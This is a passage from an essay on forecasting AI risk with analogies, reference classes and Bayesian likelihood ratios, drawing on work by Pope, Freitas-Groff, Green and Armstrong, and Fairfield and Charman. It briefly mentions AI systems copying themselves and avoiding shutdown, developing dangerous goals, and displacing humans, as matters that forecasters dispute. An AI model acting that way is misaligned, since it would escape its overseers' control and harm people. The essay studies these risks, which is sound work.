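| Capability can jump abruptly | Intelligent beings develop technology slowly and steadily | Yes |

The effect doesn't weaken the first two claims as statements of what is possible, because one success proves possibility, however lucky it was. But it weakens any inference about how often blind search reaches intelligence or produces inner optimisers. Other animals help support the second claim, because a crow that plans how to reach its food is an inner optimiser, and we could have existed without it.

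The third claim is mostly safe, because people devoted to spreading their genes could have wondered about evolution too. The exception is a divergence so bad that the species dies out before anyone wonders. This matters for Cannell's argument that the size of the human population shows how well our goals serve our genes. In the earlier illustration, the fact that a species was numerous favoured small divergence over large by a factor of 1.8. If nearly all the species that failed to become numerous died out before anyone wondered about evolution, then under self-sampling, with enough planets, that factor falls towards 1.

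The fourth claim is also mostly safe. The people in Mowshowitz's slow, fitness-loving civilisation would have had millions of years to notice their technology improving gradually. The difficulty with this claim is Pope and Christiano's objection that ordinary causes might have produced the jump without any threshold.

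## How the case was chosen and what other cases say

Observation selection limits which cases anyone can observe. People then choose among the many past cases they could compare with AI, and they tend to mention the ones that fit their conclusions.

The online post *analogy bank for ai safety* collects comparisons of this kind. In one example, an advocate of AI regulation compares AI to cigarettes, because both might do more harm than good and governments already regulate cigarettes. An opponent can choose a harmless technology instead, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared AI to ballpoint pens. Each side would probably have found a suitable comparison whether it was right or wrong, so finding one is weak evidence that it is right.

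### Choosing a case because it fits

Suppose a forecaster could reasonably compare AI with any of ten past cases. Each case supports a claim with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, independently of the others. If the forecaster picks one case at random and it supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is 2, so a forecaster who started at 20% should move to 33%.

Now suppose an advocate looks through all ten cases and reports one that supports the claim. The forecaster learns only that at least one of the ten did. The chance that none would is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%, if the claim is true, and 0.8 to the tenth power, or 10.7%, if it is false. The chance of at least one supporting case is therefore 99.4% if the claim is true and 89.3% if it is false, a ratio of only about 1.1. The forecaster should move from 20% to 22%.

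The ratio depends on how many cases the advocate could choose from. It is 1.8 with two candidates, 1.4 with five, and 1.01 with twenty. Forecasters rarely know how many candidates there were, and advocates may not know either, since few people keep count of the comparisons they considered and dropped. The pool of candidates also grows if the advocate can choose how to describe each case.

The forecaster can recover most of the lost evidence by finding out how the other nine cases turned out. Each supporting case multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each case that fails to support the claim multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

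| Supporting cases out of ten | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.07 | 21% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 66% |

If only one of ten cases supports the claim, the full record is strong evidence against it, because we would expect about four supporting cases if the claim were true and two if it were false. An advocate who reports only the supporting case can make this record look like evidence for the claim.

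People can choose a favorable analogy without being dishonest. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people stop looking once they think of an analogy that supports their forecast. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site, and looked no further. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

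People also tend to remember unusual cases. In three studies in *The least likely of times* (2005), researchers asked some people to recall an instance of an event and others to recall an atypical instance. The two groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about future events, presumably because the second group knew its examples were unusual and allowed for that. So people can sometimes correct for how a case was selected if they know about it.

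#### Was evolution chosen this way?

A deliberately chosen case can be as informative as a random one if the rule for choosing it doesn't depend on how the case turned out. Yudkowsky uses human evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimiser producing general intelligence. That rule doesn't depend on what humans ended up wanting, so if someone had adopted it before looking at human goals, the human case would keep its full likelihood ratio for claims about goals.

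But everyone who adopted the rule already knew the result, and other reasonable rules lead to other cases. Choosing "the learning process most like the training of a neural network" might lead to the human brain. Choosing "selection by people who know what they want" might lead to dog breeding, where breeders have got roughly the temperaments they selected for. A forecaster should correct very little if they think the rule about general intelligence is clearly the best one, and more if they would have found the dog-breeding rule just as natural had evolution given humans goals closer to genetic fitness.

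### Analogies that share a cause

A forecaster can compensate for a weak analogy by adding more analogies. If three analogies each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent given the claim, their combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. If all three describe the same case, the combined ratio is still 2.

Most sets of analogies are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared cause made all three cases turn out alike, and otherwise they are independent. If the claim is true, the probability that all three support it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.064, or 0.232. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008, or 0.104. The ratio is about 2.2, barely more than the 2 from a single analogy. Even a 10% chance of a shared cause lowers the ratio from 8 to 3.6, because three independent cases would seldom all support a false claim, while three linked cases all support it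 whenever one does.

The disappearance of large mammals from several continents, the extinction of New Zealand's moas and today's decline in wildlife all involve humans, so they aren't three independent cases of a newly intelligent species displacing others. If humans are destructive for reasons that don't apply to other intelligent beings, all three cases are misleading in the same way. Similarly, ten essays that cite human evolution provide only one case in total, even if each author thought of it independently.

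### Human learning instead of evolution

Pope argues that to understand how training shapes a system's goals, we should look at how people acquire their values during their lives. People form their values through experience, and evolution influenced those values only by shaping how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. If we already know how a person's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the person has experienced, knowing what evolution selected for doesn't help us predict their values.

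Pope also counts billions of people as cases of human learning, but evolution as only one. Researchers can watch people learn today, and even run experiments, but they have to guess what selection was like in the distant past. Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight as evidence on this question, evolution about 4%, and everything else, including experience with AI systems, 36%. This was a rough allocation that he said he had not considered very deeply, and he later shifted a lot of the weight towards results from current AI systems.

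The count of billions exaggerates the difference, because all these people have much the same kind of brain. Suppose the outcomes for any two people have a correlation of ρ because of features that humans share and AI systems lack. A standard statistical formula then makes *n* people worth as much as this number of independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A billion people count as about 10 independent cases if ρ is 0.1, and about 2 if ρ is 0.5. Either number is more than the single case of evolution, and human learning may also be more like AI training than evolution is, so Pope's preference could be right even though the ratio is far below a billion to one.

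On Pope's account, the results of human learning are fairly reassuring. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks they would be very unlikely to eliminate dogs if they became much more powerful. But people don't simply pursue the reward that trained them. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a relative they loved, which Pope counts as misalignment with reward.

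Human learning can produce goals that differ from the training signal but remain connected to what the learner experienced. Whether that is good news for AI depends on what developers reward. A system that keeps the values it learned would be safe if those values were the intended ones, but it would also keep any mistaken ones.

### New species or ordinary technology

Other comparisons concern what AI will do to people rather than how it acquires goals. In one, AI is like a more intelligent species arriving, and humans are like the animals that lost their habitats to us. In another, AI is like electricity or the internet, which spread gradually while people adapted.

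Each comparison implies a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose record gives forecasters a starting probability. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several such records and works out what each implies for the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counts | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
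| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | nearly 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

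The highest of these averages is about 1,200 times the lowest. The range within a class can also be wide, as with newly intelligent species, where some measures include an adjustment for humans being exceptional. The 6.7% is an ordinary weighted average, while the geometric mean for the same class, which gives small values more influence, is 0.5%.

No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions depends heavily on the forecaster's prior. Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys's prior, which gives a 6% chance that the eighth threatening invention will be fatal after seven that were not. Laplace's rule gives 11%.

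Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes of past cases. The estimates for the share of humanity's present resources that AI will control range from 5% to 60%. So the same past cases can give weak support to a forecast of extinction and much stronger support to a forecast that humans lose control of much of what they have now. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and says it involves many subjective judgments.

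#### Reference-class tennis

Critics call these disputes "reference-class tennis" because the two sides trade reference classes and end up where they began. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates can still suggest a reasonable range. Comparing classes also shows which one somebody must rely on to reach a given forecast. In this case, the more weight people give to humans' effect on other animals, the more worried they should be about AI.

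A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to newly intelligent species being the right reference class, and 80% to known extinction threats, should forecast 0.2 × 6.7% plus 0.8 × 0.005%, or about 1.3%. Reducing the 20% to 5% lowers the forecast to about 0.3%. The exact figure for asteroids and similar threats has little effect on the result. Someone who thinks one of the two classes is right but doesn't know which should use this weighted average rather than a weighted geometric mean, which would give about 0.02% with the original weights.

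The weights have to come from knowledge of AI, because both sides can accept every figure in the table. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an article arguing that AI is a normal technology, disputes six of that article's claims. Two of them are that advanced AI will spread slowly, perhaps over decades, because people will worry about its safety, and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. These are claims about mechanisms, much like Pope's claim that culture removed a bottleneck in human evolution. If advanced AI would take decades to spread, that would be a good reason to give earlier technologies more weight.

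### What 22 forecasters disagreed about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Eleven participants were sceptical, including nine *superforecasters*, people with records of unusually accurate forecasts. The other eleven were concerned, all experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks they read background material, discussed it online and by video, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

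The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

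Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap:

- **The groups had not engaged with or understood each other.** They found moderate evidence against this. Participants put in many hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.
- **They expected different things by 2030.** This explained little. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.
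- **They had different expectations about the longer term.** There was substantial evidence for this. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.
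- **They had different worldviews.** The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

The last explanation suggests that the groups were using different reference classes. The odds at a forecast of 20% are about 200 times the odds at 0.12%, so moving somebody from the lower forecast to the higher one would take nearly eight independent analogies, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Starting from newly intelligent species rather than known extinction threats makes a bigger difference than all of those analogies combined.

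The study doesn't show that those starting points caused the forecasts. Some participants may have reached their forecast another way and then found a comparison that fitted it. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts in general are. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group.

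### Is any reference class suitable?

Forecasting from the record of similar cases, which psychologists call taking the *outside view*, works well for ordinary plans. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum. He asked each member how long the team would need to prepare a proposal for the ministry of education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member about similar projects. The member said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

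The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nothing similar is possible for extinction caused by AI, because there is no suitable reference class. They place events on a spectrum by how closely the process behind a new event resembles the one behind past events. For a coin toss, the resemblance is almost perfect. For car accidents, insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, but that is accurate enough for their purposes. In 2015, no country had ever left the euro, but forecasters judging whether Greece would leave could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

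Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is much further along the spectrum. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which people have suggested as reference classes, provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They also argue that a forecaster's past record can't fill the gap. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. So a good record on elections and wars barely helps us choose between a 1% forecast of extinction and a one-in-a-million forecast.

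The dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* argues that research supporting the outside view doesn't justify trusting a comparison between things that merely look alike. In it, Plato argues that because waking comes from sleep, life must come from death. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato answers that researchers have shown the outside view to be the better predictor. But that research concerned cases like Kahneman's, in which similar teams make similar mistakes for similar reasons.

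Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". A poor match is a reason to rely less on a past case and to report a wider range, but it doesn't by itself make the case worthless as evidence. Their argument also counts against confident low forecasts as much as against high ones. And forecasters don't need one class for the whole event. They can use different records for different parts of the forecast, such as how often manufacturers sell products with serious defects, or how often AI systems learn something their developers didn't intend.

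Their objection is more convincing against using a single figure in policy, which is what they mainly oppose. They think governments owe the public an explanation for costly restrictions, and a number that depends mostly on which of two reference classes is chosen can't provide one.

Business writers are often more confident about finding a suitable reference class. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* argues that one exists even for ground-breaking inventions, and cites the music company EMI. In the 1970s EMI developed a new medical scanner and tried to build a sales business from nothing. Competitors with established sales networks overtook it, and it eventually left the market. According to the article, a reference class would have helped EMI predict its chances and choose a better strategy. But the example was chosen after its outcome was known, so it is a selected case like the ones above.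 A forecaster in 1972 could also have compared EMI with newcomers that had succeeded.

### How well people forecast from analogies

Experiments give some idea of how people actually use past cases, and how accurate they are when they do.

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant details could affect which past case people reason from. Students read about a made-up international crisis and recommended a response. Some versions contained incidental reminders of Vietnam. Others contained reminders of the Second World War, and so of the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France failed to stand up to Hitler. For instance, refugees fled in small boats in the Vietnam version and in railway boxcars in the Second World War version. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention.

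Real officials know far more about a crisis than these students did, so the effect on their decisions could be smaller. But word choice could influence the debate about AI in a similar way. Someone who hears that training "selects" networks may think of evolution, while someone who hears that it "fits" them to data may think of drawing a line through points on a graph. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither is evidence about what goals the network will have.

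#### Structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Green and Armstrong looked for a less haphazard way to forecast from analogies. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising some so that experts wouldn't recognise them. One conflict was a hostile takeover, and another was a dispute over river water between neighbouring countries. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes.

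Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of each expert's most similar case as that expert's forecast.

The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. The forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time and did better on seven of the eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong's working paper breaks the results down further. The last column below compares the odds of being right with the odds from guessing, as a rough measure of how much an expert's analogies helped.

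| Analogies the expert could think of | Forecasts | Accuracy | Odds of being right, compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% | 1.3 times |
| One | 53 | 38% | 1.6 times |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% | 3.3 times |

Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the most similar one were right 60% of the time, though this figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

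The higher accuracy of experts who thought of more than one case probably came from having a choice of cases, or from the kind of expert who can think of several, rather than from the extra evidence. The method used only the case that the expert rated most similar, and in a tie it picked the outcome with the most support. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies, the forecasts were right only 39% or 40% of the time. Rating the cases for similarity may also have helped experts avoid choosing one just because it supported their forecast, although they already knew how each case had ended when they rated it.

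Experts did worse when they ignored their own analogies. In 22 cases, their forecast contradicted the outcome their analogies pointed to. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while forecasts that followed the analogies would have been right 45% of the time. Neither more experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with other people improved accuracy.

These results come from only eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They sent the harder tasks to some groups more than others, and relatively few people completed them, so the experts who did may have been more committed. Every target was also a human conflict, and the experts could draw on many others. A forecaster thinking about AI has no such close comparisons, so one analogy may be worth even less than the 1.6 in the table suggests.

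#### Using many cases

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared ways of using past cases in business. In a study of private-equity investments, forming a whole reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In a study of film revenues, *similarity-based forecasting* produced better forecasts than regression models, which are statistical formulas fitted to past data.

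*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes similarity-based forecasting, in which several people rate how similar the new case is to each past one and a forecaster combines their ratings statistically. Suppose a studio compares a planned film with three earlier ones that earned $200 million, $50 million and $20 million, and the average similarity ratings are 8, 5 and 2. One simple way to combine them is to weight each film's earnings by its rating, which gives a forecast of $126 million. Using only the most similar film would give $200 million. When McKinsey Quarterly asked the head of a major film studio how many comparable films he typically used, he said he used one and had never used more than two.

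McKinsey Quarterly also describes an exercise in which a private-equity team forecast the return on one of its investments by going through the plan step by step. The team then looked up the average returns on similar investments. Its median forecast, about 50%, was more than double the average for the most similar ones. This suggests that the team was too optimistic, but the article doesn't give the investment's actual return, and some investments do better than similar ones.

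Films and investments suit these methods because there are many of them. Averaging over three films helps because each had a different story, cast and audience, so the errors in the individual comparisons partly cancel out. Averaging helps less with three arguments from human history if they all depend on the same facts about humans.

#### Language models and broken patterns

People often rely on too few past cases, but forecasters can also follow a long record too closely. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a 2026 blog post by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes three forecasts by agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6.

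In one case, the question was whether the Council of the European Union would amend its Iran nuclear sanctions between mid-October and the end of 2025. The Council had amended them in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment in each of two runs. No amendment came. The September changes had been a comprehensive package timed to a legal deadline in October, which left little reason to do more that year. The agent had found this information in its research and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it dismissed a long pause as contrary to "established patterns".

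Another question was whether at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. No mayoral election had reached that number since 2001, and the agent gave it a 25% chance. About 2.2 million people voted. The earlier elections had been uncompetitive, but in 2025 an independent candidate tried to mobilise voters whom the party primaries had excluded. The third forecast was made after Argentina's peso had fallen 6.5% in five days. The agent gave an 85% chance that the peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year. An election then went the way the polls had suggested, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and it ended the year down about 5%.

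In the sanctions and election examples, the agent had several past cases of the same kind, which no one has for AI. Those cases were still a poor guide because the cause of the pattern had changed. Pope makes the same objection to using human evolution to forecast AI.

The three examples don't show how common the error is, because the writer at FutureSearch found them while looking through failed forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in twenty of the events it gives a 95% chance. The writer reports seeing this error more often than the opposite one, but gives no count. A fair test would take every forecast in which an agent relied on a repeated pattern, including the successful ones, and compare the agent's confidence with how often the pattern continued.

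## Setting the likelihood ratio step by step

A forecaster who writes an estimate out in stages makes its errors easier to catch, because critics can dispute one number at a time. For a single past case, the stages are:

1. Write down the claim about the general factor and some specific rivals to it.
2. Describe the outcome in words that both sides accept.
3. Estimate how probable the outcome was if the claim is true.
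4. List causes that could have produced the outcome if the claim is false.
5. Estimate the outcome's probability under each of them, and average these probabilities, giving more weight to the more plausible causes.
6. Correct for how the case was selected.
7. Carry the changed belief about the general factor over to the target.
8. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable numbers and report the range.

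Political scientists call the study of evidence from within a single case *process tracing*, and some of them put explicit probabilities on that evidence.

### The claim and its rivals

In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) advise against comparing a claim with its denial, because a claim can be false in endlessly many ways and it is hard to say how probable the evidence would be under all of them at once.

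In their example, someone finds suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. If A is innocent, the glove would be surprising if the only other suspect is a stranger, but not very surprising if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Suppose the glove had a 30% chance of being there if A was the killer, 20% if the ex-spouse was, and 0.1% if the stranger was. It then favours A over the ex-spouse by a factor of 1.5, and A over the stranger by a factor of 300. Giving a single ratio for "A did it" against "A didn't" requires deciding how likely the ex-spouse and the stranger each are to be the killer.

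"Intelligence has no threshold" is the same kind of denial. It covers Pope's account based on culture, Christiano's account based on a late change in selection, and worlds where neither happened and humans were just lucky. The probability that humans would rise quickly differs in each case, so each needs its own estimate.

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people can estimate how likely the evidence is under a rival hypothesis only if they can imagine a world where that hypothesis is true, in enough detail to work out what else would be true there. This is easy for a biased coin and hard for somebody else's theory of AI development. A practical test is whether people who believe the rival hypothesis would accept the forecaster's summary of it. The essay also warns that if the best explanation anyone has is "I don't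 know", it is usually too early to calculate anything.

Forecasters often think of another rival explanation halfway through. Fairfield and Charman say forecasters should then start again and reassign all the starting probabilities, making them equal if they have no better idea. But equal probabilities depend on how finely the forecaster divides the rivals. A threshold would start at 1/2 against "no threshold", but at 1/4 against Pope's account, Christiano's account and luck. *Holes in Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Yao, 2020) lists flat priors among the problems with Bayesian methods because they can lead to terrible inferences. It seems better to decide how likely the threshold is first, and then divide the remaining probability among the rivals.

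#### Evidence that comes from other people

When evidence comes from a person, Fairfield and Charman recommend describing it as "this source said X" rather than as X. In their example, a president's adviser says a pension reform passed because the president won over the public. The rival explanation is that an aide bribed members of congress. The adviser might well tell the same story to hide the bribes, so the statement is weaker evidence than it would be if advisers always told the truth.

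Many people know about human prehistory mainly through essays by writers with opinions about AI. If such a writer calls the human case a failure of alignment, the reader should ask how likely the writer would have been to say the same if human goals had turned out somewhat closer to genetic fitness. A writer who was already worried about AI may have been quite likely to say it anyway. The reader can mostly avoid this problem by using the facts in the essay, such as birth rates, and ignoring the verdict.

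### Hoops and smoking guns

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence from single cases by how much finding it, or not finding it, supports or weakens an explanation. A true explanation will almost certainly pass a *hoop test*, so failing one is very damaging, but many false explanations will pass too. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would rarely turn up if the explanation were false, so finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it means little. A *doubly decisive* test is informative either way, and a *straw in the wind* is weak evidence either way.

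The smoking-gun figures in this table come from an illustration by the political scientist Andrew Bennett. The others are made up.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio if the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
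| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |

With Bennett's figures, a claim that starts at 40% probability rises to 73% if the evidence turns up, but falls only to 36% if it doesn't.

The fast human rise looks like a hoop test for the threshold claim. Steady progress from stone tools to aircraft over millions of years would have been strong evidence against the claim. The claim passed the test, but so did Pope's and Christiano's accounts. Anyone who treats the human case as a smoking gun needs a reason to think that a fast rise was unlikely without a threshold.

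#### Measuring evidence in decibels

Fairfield and Charman would drop Van Evera's categories, since evidence varies by degree and doesn't come in types. They prefer a scale from the statistician I. J. Good, who measured the weight of evidence in decibels:

weight of evidence = 10 × log10(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Multiplying ratios means adding decibels, so evidence worth 3 decibels followed by evidence worth 5 makes 8 in total. Fairfield and Charman think people judge evidence better on this scale because hearing works in a similar way. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive, whereas Bennett's smoking gun is worth only 6. In sound, 30 decibels is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation.

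The comparison with chimpanzees gave likelihood ratios of 1 to 3 in favor of a threshold, which is 0 to 5 decibels. I. J. Good thought that people can't judge differences in belief finer than about one decibel, roughly the difference between odds of 1 to 1 and 5 to 4. Ratios of 1.3 and 1.5 differ by less than that, so it isn't worth arguing about which is right.

### Averaging over models

Suppose a fast human rise was certain if there is a threshold. If there isn't one, suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a model like Pope's, in which culture also made a fast rise certain. The other 30% goes to a model in which no such cause was at work and a fast rise had a 2% chance. Without a threshold, the probability of a fast rise is then:

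0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.706

The likelihood ratio is 1/0.706, or about 1.4, which is 1.5 decibels.

Calculating a ratio for each model and then averaging the ratios gives a result 11 times too high. The ratio is 1 under the first model and 1/0.02, or 50, under the second, so the weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50, or 15.7.

To see why, imagine 1,000 planets with a threshold and 1,000 without one. All those with a threshold have a fast rise. Of those without one, 700 have something like culture, and all 700 have a fast rise, but only 6 of the other 300 do. Someone who knows only that their own planet had a fast rise is comparing 1,000 planets with 706. A ratio of 15.7 would be right only if about 64 of the planets without a threshold had a fast rise, but 700 have one because of culture alone.

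Of the planets without a threshold, 70% have something like culture, but of those that also had a fast rise, 99% do (700 out of 706). So the human rise should make people who doubt there is a threshold almost certain that some other cause was at work, but it should hardly change their view of thresholds.

As with any old evidence, the 70% must not include confidence that Pope's account gained by explaining the fast rise.

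### From the ratio to a forecast

The general-factor model turns this into a forecast. As before, suppose the general factor initially has a 30% chance of existing, and the target outcome (here, a sudden jump in AI capability) has a 60% chance if the factor exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Before the forecaster considers human evolution, the forecast is 25%.

| Chance of a fast human rise without the factor | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the factor afterwards | Forecast for AI |
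|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 70.6% (the mixture) | 1.4 | 38% | 29% |
| 2% | 50 | 96% | 58% |

The mistaken ratio of 15.7 would have given a forecast of 54%. The mixture gives 29%, which is much closer to the forecast of someone sure that culture was enough than to that of someone sure it wasn't.

Averaging the forecasts themselves also gives the wrong answer unless the forecaster first updates the weights. Suppose one adviser is sure that culture was enough and forecasts 25%, another is sure that it wasn't and forecasts 58%, and the forecaster initially gives them weights of 70% and 30%. Those weights give an average of 35%, but they leave out what the fast human rise shows about which adviser is right. The rise was certain if the first adviser is right and had a 31% chance (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02) if the second is, assuming that whether culture was enough has no bearing on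 whether there is a threshold. Updating on the rise changes the weights to 88% and 12%, which lowers the average to 29%.

#### Corrections and a range

Observation selection hardly affects this claim, but the choice of case could. If a writer considered several histories before picking the human one, the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1.4.

The forecast also depends on what corresponds to evolution in AI development. If it is the programmers, the chance of a jump given the factor might be only 20%, and the same ratio would raise the forecast from 13% to 14%.

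A forecaster can get a range by varying the numbers they are least sure of. If the chance of a fast rise without a threshold or any other special cause was 0.1% or 10% rather than 2%, the forecast still stays between 28% and 29%. The weight on Pope's model matters more. The forecast is 26% with a weight of 90% and 35% with a weight of 40%. A forecaster who finds that whole span of weights reasonable should say "26% to 35%, up from 25%". To narrow the range, they should look into whether culture was enough to cause a fast rise, rather than exactly how unlikely a fluke would have been.

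### Can anyone trust the numbers?

The political scientist Sherry Zaks (2020) concludes in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that this kind of method, in its current state, introduces more bias than it corrects. She thinks its supporters promise too much when they claim, among other things, that it helps researchers engage fully with rival explanations and protects them from confirmation bias.

Later in the debate, an invented murder showed how this can happen. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene. Credit card receipts put Bertrand at a restaurant elsewhere half an hour before someone found the body. Bertrand had left the victim a voicemail asking for some papers to be delivered near the scene that evening. Three hypotheses each start with a probability of one third: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to Adam.

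| Evidence | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's car | 65% | 10% | 65% |
| Bertrand's receipts | 14% | 0.5% | 14% |
| The voicemail | 5% | 10% | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 92% chance that the two men conspired, even though there is no direct evidence that they knew each other. None of the probabilities looks extreme except the 0.5%, which hardly affects the result.

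The car and the receipts are equally probable whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so they can't favour a conspiracy over Adam acting alone. The 92% comes almost entirely from the voicemail. If Bertrand often sent the victim on errands like this, the 5% might be 30%, and the chance of a conspiracy would fall to 67%. The equal starting probabilities are also doubtful. If a conspiracy started at 5% and the other two hypotheses split the rest equally, the original figures would raise its probability to 56%.

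Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defend the method against critics, partly by clarifying which hypotheses count as rivals. "Adam is guilty" and "Bertrand is guilty" aren't proper rivals, because both could be true, but "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "both" are. They also observe that Bayes' rule just rearranges a basic rule of probability, so it holds whatever the hypotheses are. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), Bennett recalls a colleague, Macartan Humphreys, saying that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgements researchers already had to make.

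This is a good answer to the charge that researchers would be better off without the method. An investigator who announced that Adam and Bertrand had conspired would also have been assuming something about the voicemail, but nobody could have found or tested the assumption. Still, this answer doesn't make the 92% any more reliable. Fairfield and Charman themselves say that assigning these numbers is partly arbitrary, and that one of the main uses of the method is to find out exactly where people disagree. In their worked example, they compared four explanations of a 2005 tax reform in Chile using six observations, then checked how much the conclusion changed with different starting probabilities and likelihood ratios.

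#### Calibrating likelihood ratios

Forecasters can check probabilities against outcomes. About 20% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely will happen. Forecasters can't tell from a single outcome whether a likelihood ratio was right, but they can check many ratios together once they learn which claims were true. Suppose 100 claims each start at 50%, and a forecaster judges that the evidence for each has a ratio of 3. If that is right, about 75 of the claims should be true. If only 60 are, the ratio should have been about 60/40, or 1.5.

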